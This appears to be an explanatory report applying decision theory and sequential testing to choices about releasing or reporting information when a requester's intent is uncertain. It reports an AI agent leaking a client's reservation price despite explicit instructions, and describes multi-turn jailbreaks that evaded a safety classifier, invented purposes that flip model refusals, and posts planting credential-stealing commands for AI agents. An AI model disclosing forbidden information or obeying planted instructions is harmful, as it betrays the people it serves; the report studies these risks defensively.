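# Irreversible disclosure decisions when intent is uncertain

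## The problem and its terms

An irreversible disclosure decision is a choice about whether to share information that cannot be taken back once shared. The choice is difficult when the result depends on what another party intends to do and evidence about that party is still coming in. Doctors, bank staff and security researchers routinely make such decisions. AI systems now make them too, since they constantly answer strangers and often hold other people's data. The theory comes from statistical decision theory, which covers choice under uncertainty; sequential testing, which covers when to stop collecting evidence; the economics of irreversible choice, which covers the value of keeping an option open; and game theory, which covers opponents who adapt to the decision rule they face.

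The problem commonly arises when an AI assistant gets a series of technical questions from the same user. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks about the precursor materials of an explosive, then about reaction conditions, then about purification. Each question looks innocuous alone, and a curious student could send the same ones in the same order. To test existing filters, Shen and colleagues built 8,000 attack conversations of this kind and 8,000 harmless ones that share their vocabulary, then ran the filters on a held-out part of the set. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, received the whole conversation at every turn and still missed 99.8% of the attacks. The attacks had all already succeeded against a commercial model, so the figure overstates how well an average attack would do, but it is still a good measure of how little a patient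 attacker needs to reveal.

In a second case, one company's AI agent receives a request for a client's records from another company's agent. Whether to send them depends on who is asking and what for. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data, which a physician may properly see and a bank's loan officer may not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, points out that an agent cannot inspect the design, settings or running state of another company's agent, so the agent holding the records has little evidence of who is asking or why. An agent may also disclose information without deliberately choosing to. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) records a test negotiation over a commercial lease in which the seller's agent, while confirming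 the agreed terms, sent the buyer's agent its client's reservation price of $350,000 (the lowest the client would accept), although its instructions expressly forbade this. The agreement passed every automated check, and the judge scored the seller's agent 9 out of 10 for discretion.

The last case is a chat service whose user describes violence. A filter flags the conversation, an employee reads it, and the company has to decide whether to call the police. In June 2025, OpenAI went through these steps with the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. It did not call the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, acknowledged in a letter to a Canadian minister that violence may be imminent even when a user never mentions a target, a means or a time.

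In each case a *holder*, human or AI, has information and must decide whether to disclose it to a *requester*. The requester may be a user, another AI agent, or whoever wrote an instruction that the holder reads. A requester is *hostile* if it would use the information to do serious harm and *honest* if it would not. The holder cannot see which kind it is dealing with, but evidence arrives in pieces, such as another message, an answer to a question, or a call back from an employer. So the holder has to decide when to act as well as whether to.

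The holder also cannot undo the disclosure. Reid and colleagues note that when data passes between organisations, the sender cannot reverse the transfer alone, and its remedies (cooperation, contractual disputes, the courts) work at human or legal speed. For an agent that agrees to an unauthorised purchase, they suggest a cooling-off period in which its owner can cancel. Knowledge cannot be cancelled this way, and nearly all the measures they list against leaked data work before anything is sent, such as filters on outgoing messages or placeholder codes in place of real names and birth dates. The one recovery measure they list for leaks is a plan, agreed in advance, for how everyone will respond.

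### Release and report

"Disclosure" covers two acts. A *release* gives information to the requester, whose intent is in doubt. A *report* gives a third party, such as the police, an employer or a possible victim, information about a person. The assistant with the chemistry questions and the agent with the client's records are deciding whether to release information, while the chat service is deciding whether to make a report.

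Waiting can prevent harm when a holder is deciding whether to release information, but it can allow harm when the holder is deciding whether to report a suspicion. A holder who withholds information can usually release it later. If a support desk turns a caller away on Monday and confirms the caller's job on Tuesday, an honest caller has lost a day and a hostile one has gained nothing. But if a holder delays a report and the suspicion is right, the suspected person may act on Monday night, and a report on Tuesday would come too late to prevent it.

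Some refusals cannot be reversed. Someone who needs a dose for a poisoned child cannot come back tomorrow, so refusing them is as final as releasing the information. Reports can also do permanent harm. A holder can send the police a correction, but officers may already have gone to an innocent person's door, and whoever received the name still knows it. A holder deciding whether to report therefore risks an irreversible loss whether it reports wrongly or wrongly stays silent. In most decisions about releasing information, only a mistaken release is irreversible.

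Greater suspicion that someone is hostile also weakens the case for releasing information to them and strengthens the case for reporting them. But evidence strong enough to justify refusing someone may be too weak to justify reporting them. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 on evidence that it judged too weak for a referral to the police. Whether or not that judgment was right, it is coherent to require stronger evidence for calling the authorities than for ending a service.

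### Intent, capability and who is asking

A requester's intent is what they want to do, and their capability is what they could do with the skills and information they have. Serious deliberate harm requires both, and releasing information changes only capability.

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI models that take images as well as text, separates intent from capability. It pairs conversations about the same picture of a cliff. In one, the user first wants to know where it would be easiest to push a person over the edge. In the other, the user first wants to know how to stay safe there. The follow-up questions are alike, so the answers would give both users much the same capability, but a model should refuse the first user and answer the second. However, the hostile user states the plan in the opening message, which real hostile users have good reason to avoid. The test therefore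 measures whether a model keeps track of a stated intent, which is much easier than inferring an unstated one.

Shen and colleagues define their danger point by capability, as the first turn at which the information already given, together with the answer about to be sent, would be enough for a capable person to carry out the harm. That point depends on the answers as well as the questions. If two users send identical questions, the one who gets only high-level guidance may never reach it. The definition identifies the irreversible step but isn't enough to decide whether to take it, because an honest chemist who receives a sufficient answer harms nobody.

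Holders who confuse the two make predictable mistakes. They see a fluent expert as threatening because the expert could do damage, even though an honest professional is expected to be fluent. They also assume a clumsy beginner is safe, but a complete answer adds most to the capability of someone who could not have worked it out alone.

AI agents raise the further question of whose intent is at stake. An agent that reads emails and web pages takes in text from people who are not its user, and some of that text consists of instructions. Reid and colleagues describe posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that address the agents reading them. Some tell the agent to run a command with blanks for its own login credentials. A risk assessment they cite counted 506 such attempts on the platform in 72 hours, with 60 duplicate posts from a single actor. Another investigation found that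 anyone could edit an existing post without logging in, so a vetted post could become hostile later.

When an agent encounters a post that contains a request, the requester is the post's author. Even if the user has been a loyal customer for ten years, that is no evidence about a stranger who planted a line of text on a page the user asked the agent to summarise. The holder also can't count on a person noticing in time. Agents act with less human oversight than chatbots, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives this as a reason they have more room to misread what users intend.

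When the requester is itself an agent, "intent" must be read slightly more broadly. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may bargain in bad faith even though its owner committed to fair dealing, because the behaviour emerges while the agent runs. The holder's concern is how the other side would use the information, so an agent that would use a client's records in a seriously harmful way counts as hostile here, even if the company behind it is decent.

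### A running example, and the arithmetic

A manufacturer's support agent, which may be a person or an AI, has the details of an unpatched flaw in a pump controller. Someone writes in, says they run a plant that uses the controller, and asks for the details. An honest plant operator could use them to protect the pumps until a patch arrives, but an attacker could use them to take over pumps at every plant with the same controller model.

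All the numbers in this example are invented, both here and later in the report. Releasing the information to an honest requester has a value of 10, releasing it to a hostile one has a value of −990, and withholding it has a value of 0. The 10 therefore already includes whatever an honest requester loses by being refused. The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions between the values matter. In this setting, 0.5% of the people who make this request are hostile.

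That last figure is the *base rate*, the share of hostile requesters among everyone who makes the same request in the same setting:

5 hostile ÷ 1,000 requesters = 0.5%

The definition includes "in the same setting" because the same question may come from different people through a public web form than through a portal for registered customers. Suppose the support agent released the details to all 1,000. It would gain 995 × 10 = 9,950 and lose 5 × 990 = 4,950, for an average net gain of about 5 per request. A holder with no further evidence and no chance to get any should therefore release. But this result is sensitive to the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the same policy would lose an average of 10 per request, and few holders know their base rate to within a factor of four.

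Evidence moves the holder away from the base rate, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how far. It is the number of times likelier a piece of evidence is from a hostile requester than from an honest one. Say the request comes from a free email account, and 60% of hostile requesters write from such accounts against 20% of honest ones:

60% ÷ 20% = 3

A question is evidence of intent only if attackers and honest engineers differ in how likely they are to ask it. Nearly everyone in both groups will ask how the flaw works, so that question is almost no evidence of intent.

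To combine the two, it is easiest to state the base rate as odds, 5 hostile to 995 honest. These are the prior odds, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds:

(5 ÷ 995) × 3 = 15 ÷ 995

The *posterior* is the same result expressed as the probability that the requester is hostile, given all the evidence so far. Here it is 15 in 1,010, or about 1.5%. The free email account tripled the odds of hostility, but the requester is still almost certainly honest.

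Is 1.5% too much? That depends on the *threshold*, the posterior at which the best act changes. With these values it lies at 1%, where the expected gain from release exactly matches the expected loss (the general formula comes with the discussion of how to set it):

0.99 × 10 = 0.01 × 990

Releasing the information is better than withholding it only if the probability that the requester intends harm is below 1%. This requester's email address has raised the probability above that. If the support agent had to give a final answer now, it should refuse, even though about 98 or 99 of every 100 people it refused on these grounds would be plant operators with a real problem.

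But it may not have to answer now. A *stopping rule* tells the holder, after each new piece of evidence, whether to act or to keep observing. One such rule for the support desk would be to release once the posterior falls below 0.3%, refuse for good once it rises above 5%, and ask another question anywhere in between. At 1.5% the agent asks. Suppose it asks for a version number that appears only on the controller's own screen, which 90% of honest requesters can supply and 15% of hostile ones can. A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 15 ÷ 90, or one sixth:

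(15 ÷ 995) × (1 ÷ 6) = 2.5 ÷ 995

The posterior drops to 0.25% and the agent releases the details. The limits of 0.3% and 5% are invented, like everything else in the example, and sequential tests are the standard method for choosing them well. They are far apart because, in the support desk case, another question takes an honest operator only a few minutes. If a company deciding whether to call the police used limits this far apart, a dangerous person would be free to act while it waited for more evidence.

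## Setting the threshold for release

A support agent that has to answer now, with no chance to ask anything further, only needs to compare two averages. Let p be the posterior, B the benefit of releasing the information to an honest requester, and L the loss from releasing it to a hostile one. Both B and L are differences from what would happen if the agent withheld the information. On average a release is worth

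(1 − p) × B − p × L

and withholding is worth 0. The first expression equals B − p × (B + L), so a release is worth more than nothing only when

p < B ÷ (B + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. For the pump controller, where B is 10 and L is 990, this gives the 1% stated earlier. The expected value of release is 10 − 1,000p, so it falls by 1 for each 0.1 percentage point increase in p. This threshold assumes the holder decides now. A holder that expects to learn more soon has reason to use a lower one.

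The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so the manufacturer doesn't have to assign a monetary value to a pump attack. It can instead estimate how many honest operators it would have to help to make up for helping one attacker. With the invented numbers, the answer is 99. A manufacturer that thinks it is closer to 1,000 should use a threshold of about 0.1%.

| Change to the example | Threshold | Posterior | Average value of a release |
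|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| B doubles to 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 15 |
| B halves to 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| L doubles to 1,980 | 0.5% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| L rises tenfold to 9,900 | 0.1% | 0.5% | −40 |
| The posterior triples | 1% | 1.5% | −5 |

The posterior and the threshold are separate numbers that are easy to conflate. The severity of an attack lowers the threshold, but it is not evidence about who is writing. An agent who thinks "an attack would be terrible, so I had better assume this person is an attacker" has counted the harm twice, once in L and again in p.

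### Information that is available elsewhere

Because B and L measure what a release changes, both shrink when the requester could easily get the information elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, lists this "counterfactual impact" among the things Claude should weigh.

People often treat easy availability as a reason to release, but the arithmetic supports that only in part. Suppose half the honest operators and half the attackers would find the details of the pump flaw anyway. Then B falls to 5 and L to 495, and the threshold is still 1%. The decision matters half as much, and the right answer is the same. The threshold moves only if one group is better at finding the information than the other:

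- If 90% of attackers would find it but only 50% of operators, B is 5 and L is 99, and the threshold rises to 4.8%.
- If 90% of operators would find it (through the manufacturer's customer portal, say) but only 50% of attackers, B is 1 and L is 495, and the threshold drops to 0.2%.

Available information scattered over thirty web pages is harder to use than a finished answer, especially for a beginner. What a requester can get elsewhere also depends partly on what other holders decide. If every AI service releases something because the others would, it becomes available everywhere, even though each service's reasoning looked sound by itself.

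### One answer for everyone who asks

The base rate describes a group of people whose requests look the same to the holder, so the holder is choosing one answer for all of them.

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to the whole group, since Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Suppose they ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of them are curious or want to stay safe, the answer is easy to find, and it adds little to what a malicious user could do. Claude should therefore probably say which chemicals to keep apart, and why.

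The same exercise leads to refusals for other tasks. Anthropic says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It would have Claude carry out other tasks even if most requesters had bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Refusing at one hostile user in 1,000 makes sense if L is at least 999 times B, and refusing at one in a million requires L to be about a million times B. Helping a mostly hostile group makes sense only if B is larger than L.

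So under a single policy, one request can be granted and another refused even though both have the same base rate of hostile requesters. In the table below, which again uses invented values, 0.5% of the people making each request are hostile.

| Request | B | L | Threshold | Average value of a release | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals to keep apart | 1 | 10 | 9% | 0.9 | Release |
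| Details of the pump flaw | 10 | 990 | 1% | 5 | Release |
| A step in making a pathogen deadlier | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% | about −50,000 | Withhold |

The honest pathogen researcher gets a refusal despite having ten times as much to gain as the plant operator. Anthropic openly accepts this loss and wants Claude to refuse to provide content that would give real help towards a biological weapon, even when the user is probably working on something like a vaccine.

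Who belongs in the imagined group depends on everything the holder can see. A business that builds a product on Claude can give it standing instructions that change who is plausibly asking. If the business says that Claude is working with medical teams in intensive care, Anthropic wants Claude to be more willing to answer a risky question about medication. If the business tells Claude to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, whatever users claim about themselves, Claude should probably decline. Anthropic also limits the document to its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. That seems right, since a model that serves only a vetted group faces a different base rate.

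Thinking in policies has a drawback when the holder is an AI system, because a model that misjudges L can make the same mistake in every conversation. Twenty human support agents who misjudge L will probably make different mistakes.

Anthropic also tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, because other safeguards exist. In the formula, a safeguard halves L if it stops half of the attacks that Claude would let through. If a disguised request gets past both Claude and the filter behind it, the filter does not reduce L for that request.

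Some of Anthropic's guidance does not fit the formula. Under that guidance, a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm. Most people would agree, but a town that loses its water supply is harmed just as much whoever is to blame. Claude is also meant to be more hesitant about step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because handing them over readily would be out of character for Claude. A holder that cares only about consequences could also hesitate, because people who ask for a recipe are probably more likely to intend harm than people who ask what to avoid.

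### Judging the answer instead of the person

Everything so far needs a value for p, which is often the least reliable number in the calculation. A rival approach depends much less on p because it is based on whether the answer itself would be dangerous.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that developers traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They argue that this training is brittle when users obscure their intent. They also consider it poorly suited to "dual-use" requests, which seek information with both harmless and harmful uses, because a model can often answer these safely in general terms. OpenAI's summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework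 display. The user may be preparing for July 4 or building explosives. Under the newer method, introduced with GPT-5, training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. OpenAI says this improved both safety and helpfulness, especially on dual-use topics.

The pump example shows why a middle option helps so much. Suppose the support agent can tell operators how to protect the controller (take it off the internet, restrict who can log in) without explaining the flaw. Say this advice is worth 7 to an honest operator, and costs 20 if it goes to an attacker, who learns a little about where to look. At the base rate it is worth

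0.995 × 7 − 0.005 × 20 ≈ 6.9

which beats the 5 from releasing the full details. The agent should now add the details only if their extra benefit of 3 outweighs their extra loss of 970. That lowers the threshold for full release from 1% to 3 ÷ 973, or about 0.3%. The protective advice remains better than silence up to a posterior of 7 ÷ 27, or 26%. Anywhere between 0.3% and 26% the best answer is the same, so an agent that puts the posterior at 2% when it should be 20% still answers correctly. I.e. the middle option removes most of the need to read intent accurately, which is the best argument for judging content.

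A second argument is that users can easily invent a purpose. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares two prompts that asked for identical actions, including extracting secret credentials and deleting audit logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other, and the only difference that mattered was the stated intent. An attacker who is refused therefore only has to state a different purpose.

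Irregular proposes rating each request for help with hacking or cyber defence on five scales, while ignoring what the user says about their purpose:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm could follow if the user were an attacker
- how much technical expertise the response would show
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

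These factors correspond to the parts of the threshold rule. The attack scales together estimate L, the help to defenders is B, and the frequency of legitimate requests is a rough guide to the base rate, though Irregular treats it as a weak signal. So even a content rule depends on an assumption about intent, made once for each type of request rather than for each person asking. Irregular acknowledges that its method is limited because experts currently rate prompts by hand and because they rate each prompt alone, which lets an attacker spread a harmful task over several harmless-looking prompts.

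One reason to consider intent is that protective advice gives each honest operator 7, when the full details would have given 10. If the support agent could tell perfectly who was hostile, it would average 9.95 per request, about 3 more than it gets by giving everyone the advice. It will never do that well, but a manufacturer with a customer register might recover a good part of the difference, whereas a rule based only on the answer would recover none of it.

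Ignoring intent also fails when a user announces a plan. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister, even though whittling instructions aren't dangerous by any sensible standard for content. It also says that Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to be joking.

The two approaches agree whenever the holder could not realistically get enough evidence to move the posterior across the threshold. In the pathogen example, the threshold is one in 100,000, and no conversation with a stranger could make a holder that sure of the stranger's honesty, so a holder that studies intent and a holder that ignores it will both refuse. For the household chemicals, both will answer nearly everyone. They disagree about requests like the one for the pump flaw, where ordinary evidence can put the posterior on either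 side of the threshold.

OpenAI appears to have decided that ChatGPT should refuse to give detailed accounts of past mass attacks. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would no longer reconstruct such attacks, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and even when the details are available elsewhere online. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. The policy is defensible if few honest people need a reconstruction, so that B is small, and if having one ready-made helps an imitator. The drawback is that ChatGPT will also refuse historians and journalists.

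In practice, neither company follows one approach alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical and political talk of violence from dangerous talk, which requires judging intent. The October changes also rely partly on intent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that ChatGPT will become more conservative with information open to misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs. Anthropic looks closely at who is asking but has a fixed limit on biological weapons. Combining a fixed limit on content with judgments of intent below that limit is probably better than either approach alone, because the limit reduces the damage a successful lie can do.

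### Publication

Publishing information releases it to everyone, hostile readers included. If 0.5% of readers are hostile, the chance of at least one among 1,000 readers is

1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99.3%

and for anything on the open internet it is as good as certain. A publisher therefore learns nothing useful by asking about intent. It has to judge the content, and compare the total benefit to honest readers with the total harm that hostile ones would do.

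These totals don't rise in proportion to the number of readers. One capable attacker may do all the possible damage, in which case fifty more add little. Publication also reaches attackers who would never have risked writing to the support desk, but it warns operators who didn't know there was anything to ask about. The net effect depends largely on whether defenders can use the information faster than attackers can.

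In 2026, Anthropic released some findings and withheld others of the same kind. In July it published two attacks that its researchers had discovered with an AI model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that one significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so L was low, and other cryptographers could learn from the details.

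The later findings were different. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement also does not name an affected algorithm.

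It does give readers a good deal to act on: the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US standards agency NIST, and everyone should move to those standards faster. Like the support desk's middle option, but on a much larger scale, it gives defenders the remedy without giving attackers the method. Attackers do learn that there is something to find and that two groups found it independently, but the companies could hardly have explained the urgency without admitting that much. The remedy is also slow. Even after bringing their own migration forward from several years out, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish only in the first half of 2027.

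The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports care of this kind but wants to confine it to disclosure. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to assess and fix the problem. Slowing the research itself is a different matter. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a laboratory that stops looking loses its early warning while its adversaries carry on. Goldwasser also credits decades of open inquiry and peer review for the strength of modern cryptography. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.)

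If others will soon make the same discovery, keeping it secret prevents less harm, which is a reason to publish. Goldwasser's position is still consistent if secrecy only has to last until defenders have replaced the weak systems. The longer secrecy continues after that, the less it protects and the more harm it does, because outside experts can't check unpublished work. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't specify whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin signatures, so honest owners already can't tell whether they are exposed.

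### When the numbers are uncertain

According to The Rupture Brief, on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, because the first is about severity and the second is about timing and reach. But people estimating L from the two announcements could reasonably arrive at figures that differ by a factor of 100.

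When L is much larger than B, the threshold is close to B ÷ L, so an error in L passes straight through to it. Suppose the pump manufacturer is 90% sure that L is 990 but sees a 10% chance that an attack would spread and cost 99,000. The average loss is

0.9 × 990 + 0.1 × 99,000 = 10,791

and the threshold is 10 ÷ 10,801, or about 0.09%. The manufacturer still thinks the original figure is very probably right, yet its threshold has dropped to less than a tenth of what it was, and at a base rate of 0.5% it should now withhold the details. It must average the losses before calculating the threshold. If it calculated a threshold for each case and averaged those, it would get 0.9% and release.

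For the worst catastrophes, even the average is a guess. A holder that treats L as infinite gets a threshold of zero and can never release anything conceivably linked to disaster, which includes most of chemistry. It also ignores the disasters that withholding might cause, such as a vaccine arriving late. Anthropic handles a few extreme cases with fixed rules that no instruction can change, including one against helping to create biological weapons. A fixed rule makes sense where every plausible value of L leads to refusal, because recalculating could only introduce mistakes. It makes less sense for something like the pump flaw, where some plausible values favor release and others favor refusal.

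The base rate can be just as uncertain. Suppose the support desk knows only that it lies between 0.1% and 1.5%. With the original values, a release is worth 9 at the low end and −5 at the high end. If the desk considers every rate in the range equally likely, it can use the midpoint of 0.8%, because the value of a release falls in a straight line as the rate rises. The release is then worth 2, so the desk should go ahead. A desk that prepares for the worst case would refuse because of the possible −5. A third method, minimax regret, is to choose the act that could fall short of the best choice by the least. The largest possible shortfall is 5 for releasing and 9 for withholding, so the desk should release under this method too.

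Preparing for the worst case seems too cautious here, since it gives up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 5, and anyone who can imagine a slightly higher base rate can force a refusal. The choice of method matters less as the stakes rise. If L were 99,000 and the base rate could be anything from 0.001% to 1.5%, a release would gain about 9 at best and lose about 1,475 at worst, and the desk would refuse under all three methods.

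## Updating on evidence as it arrives

At the support desk, the prior odds that a requester is hostile are 5 to 995, or 1:199. The 1% threshold corresponds to odds of 1:99. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of evidence that would reverse the decision:

(1 ÷ 99) ÷ (1 ÷ 199) = 199 ÷ 99 ≈ 2

So the agent should release the details by default, but withhold them if it sees evidence roughly twice as likely to come from a hostile requester as from an honest one. Evidence that weak turns up in almost every conversation. If the agent simply acted on the latest posterior, its decision would depend on which message it happened to stop at, so it needs a stopping rule.

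### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The standard rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald designed in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019). The holder first chooses two error rates: α, the acceptable chance of judging an honest requester hostile, and β, the acceptable chance of judging a hostile requester honest. It then keeps a running product, which starts at 1. At each new signal, the holder

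1. multiplies the product by the signal's likelihood ratio
2. stops and judges the requester hostile if the product is at least (1 − β) ÷ α
3. stops and judges the requester honest if the product is at most β ÷ (1 − α)
4. waits for another signal if the product is between the two

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries are

0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and 0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105

Here is how the test might go at the support desk:

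| Signal | Hostile | Honest | Likelihood ratio | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes from a free email account | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Supplies the version number | 15% | 90% | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| Asks which other plants use the controller | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| Says when the pumps next stop for maintenance | 30% | 60% | 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.62% |
| Takes a call on the plant's published number | 10% | 80% | 1/8 | 0.156 | 0.08% |
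| Asks how to check for past intrusions | 20% | 40% | 1/2 | 0.078 | 0.04% |

The sixth signal takes the product below 0.105, so the agent stops and judges the requester honest. Wald's test doesn't use the base rate, so the posterior column is only for comparison. An agent that acted on the 1% threshold after every message would have refused, released, refused and released again within the first four.

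The boundaries limit errors because a hostile requester is at least 18 times as likely as an honest one to produce any sequence of signals that ends at the upper boundary. Even if every hostile requester ended there, at most one in 18 honest requesters, or 5.6%, would. By the same argument, at most 10.5% of hostile requesters end at the lower boundary. Both limits are slightly above the rates the holder asked for, but the product usually jumps past a boundary, which makes the actual error rates lower than these limits.

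How often a verdict is right depends on both these rates and the share of requesters who are hostile. Among 1,000 requesters, 5 are hostile, and the agent would correctly identify 4 or 5 of them. It would also judge about 50 of the 995 honest requesters hostile, so about 50 of its 54 "hostile" verdicts, or 11 in 12, would be wrong. The test is still useful because releasing the details only to people judged honest would average about 9 per request, before any deduction for asking the questions, while releasing to everyone averages 5. Perfect knowledge would give 9.95.

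### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Surprisingly, this holds whether the requester is honest or hostile, so there is no trade-off between clearing honest people quickly and catching hostile ones quickly. Wald had already argued that the test was efficient, but ignored overshoot, the amount by which the evidence passes the threshold for stopping.

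Deciding when to stop as evidence arrives can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) analyses a coin with a known amount of bias in an unknown direction. The best rule is to keep tossing until heads or tails leads by a fixed number. If the coin lands on its favoured side 60% of the time, waiting for a lead of six gives the wrong answer about 8% of the time and takes 25 tosses on average. Fixing the number of tosses in advance would require about 47 for the same accuracy.

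Skibinsky (1963) sets out the theorem's strict assumptions in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, which also repairs some omissions in the original proof. The observations must be independent and follow the same distribution, and the tester must know in advance that it is one of two specific distributions. A support conversation meets none of these conditions. Each message depends on the ones before it, a phone call and an email address aren't draws from the same distribution, and nobody knows exactly how hostile requesters behave. The test also assumes that a requester who is hostile at the end was hostile at the start, so detecting hostile intent that begins partway through takes a different method.

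The theorem also counts observations rather than time. A ten-minute phone call counts the same as a glance at an email address, and an hour lost by a plant operator doesn't count at all.

### Letting costs set the boundaries

Wald's test leaves the choice of 5% and 10% to the user. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead derive the boundaries from the cost of observations and the loss from acting wrongly. At each stage, the holder either acts or takes another observation, whichever has the better expected result. The paper characterises the best rule under very general assumptions, and solves it explicitly when there are two possible acts, sampling is random, and the cost is proportional to the number of observations.

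This method is closely related to Wald's. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains that the 1948 proof itself works by showing that the test minimises a weighted sum of error rates and sample sizes.

For the pump controller, suppose the agent can ask only for the version number, which 90% of honest requesters and 15% of hostile ones can supply. Let c be the cost of asking, including the requester's time. If the agent asks and then releases only after a correct answer, the average value is

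0.90 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.15 × p × 990 − c = 9 − 157.5p − c

Releasing at once is worth 10 − 1,000p, and refusing at once is worth 0. Asking is better than releasing at once when p is above (1 + c) ÷ 842.5, and better than refusing at once when p is below (9 − c) ÷ 157.5.

| Cost of asking | Release below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 5.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.30% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.71% | 2.5% |
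| 7.4 | 1% | 1% |

At a cost of 1.5 per question, the limits are close to the example's original 0.3% and 5%. As the cost rises, the limits move closer together, and at about 7.4 they meet at 1%, the threshold for an agent that has to answer now.

To allow for more questions, the holder works backwards, using the value of having one question left, found as above, to calculate the value of having two. If the agent had a second, independent question just as good as the version number, also at a cost of 1.5, the lower limit would fall only slightly, but the upper limit would rise from 4.8% to about 18%. It would then be worth giving even a fairly suspicious requester the chance to answer both. Working backwards through a long series of different questions takes a computer, and Pabbaraju and colleagues note that people often use approximate boundaries because the exact ones are hard to derive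 from costs.

In this version, the base rate affects how much evidence the agent needs. At a cost of 1.5, the limits correspond to 0.59 and 9.95 on Wald's running product when the base rate is 0.5%, and to 0.15 and 2.45 when it is 2%. At the higher base rate, the agent therefore needs stronger evidence to release and weaker evidence to refuse. This is an advantage over fixed error rates, as long as the holder has some idea of the base rate.

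A holder that uses cost-based limits will often stop much sooner, and may release the details before important evidence arrives. If the agent in the worked sequence had been limited to one question, it would have released the details after the version number, at a posterior of 0.25%. The question about which other plants use the controller would then have raised the posterior above 1%, when the agent could no longer take the details back.

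### Only one verdict is final

Wald's test ends with either verdict, but a support agent who refuses a request can still grant it later. Suppose the product of the likelihood ratios had reached 18 and the agent had refused. A week later, one of the manufacturer's own field engineers confirms having installed the controller at the requester's plant, which is 50 times likelier if the requester is honest. Under Wald's test, this confirmation would come too late to change the verdict. But the product is now 18 ÷ 50 = 0.36 and the posterior probability that the requester is dishonest is 0.18%, so the agent should release the details.

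The agent should therefore stop asking questions when it reaches the upper boundary, but keep the product in case new evidence arrives. The lower boundary needs more care because crossing it is the only decision the agent can't reverse. This also affects the choice of α and β. An agent that can revise its refusals can accept a higher α, since some of the honest people it turns away will return with better evidence.

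### Evidence that repeats itself

Suppose a requester uses correct engineering terms in three messages, and honest requesters are twice as likely as hostile ones to do so in any one message. Someone who knows the vocabulary in the first message will still know it in the third, so the later messages add little evidence. The likelihood ratio of hostile to honest for all three messages together is probably close to 1/2, rather than the 1/8 the agent would get by multiplying three ratios of 1/2.

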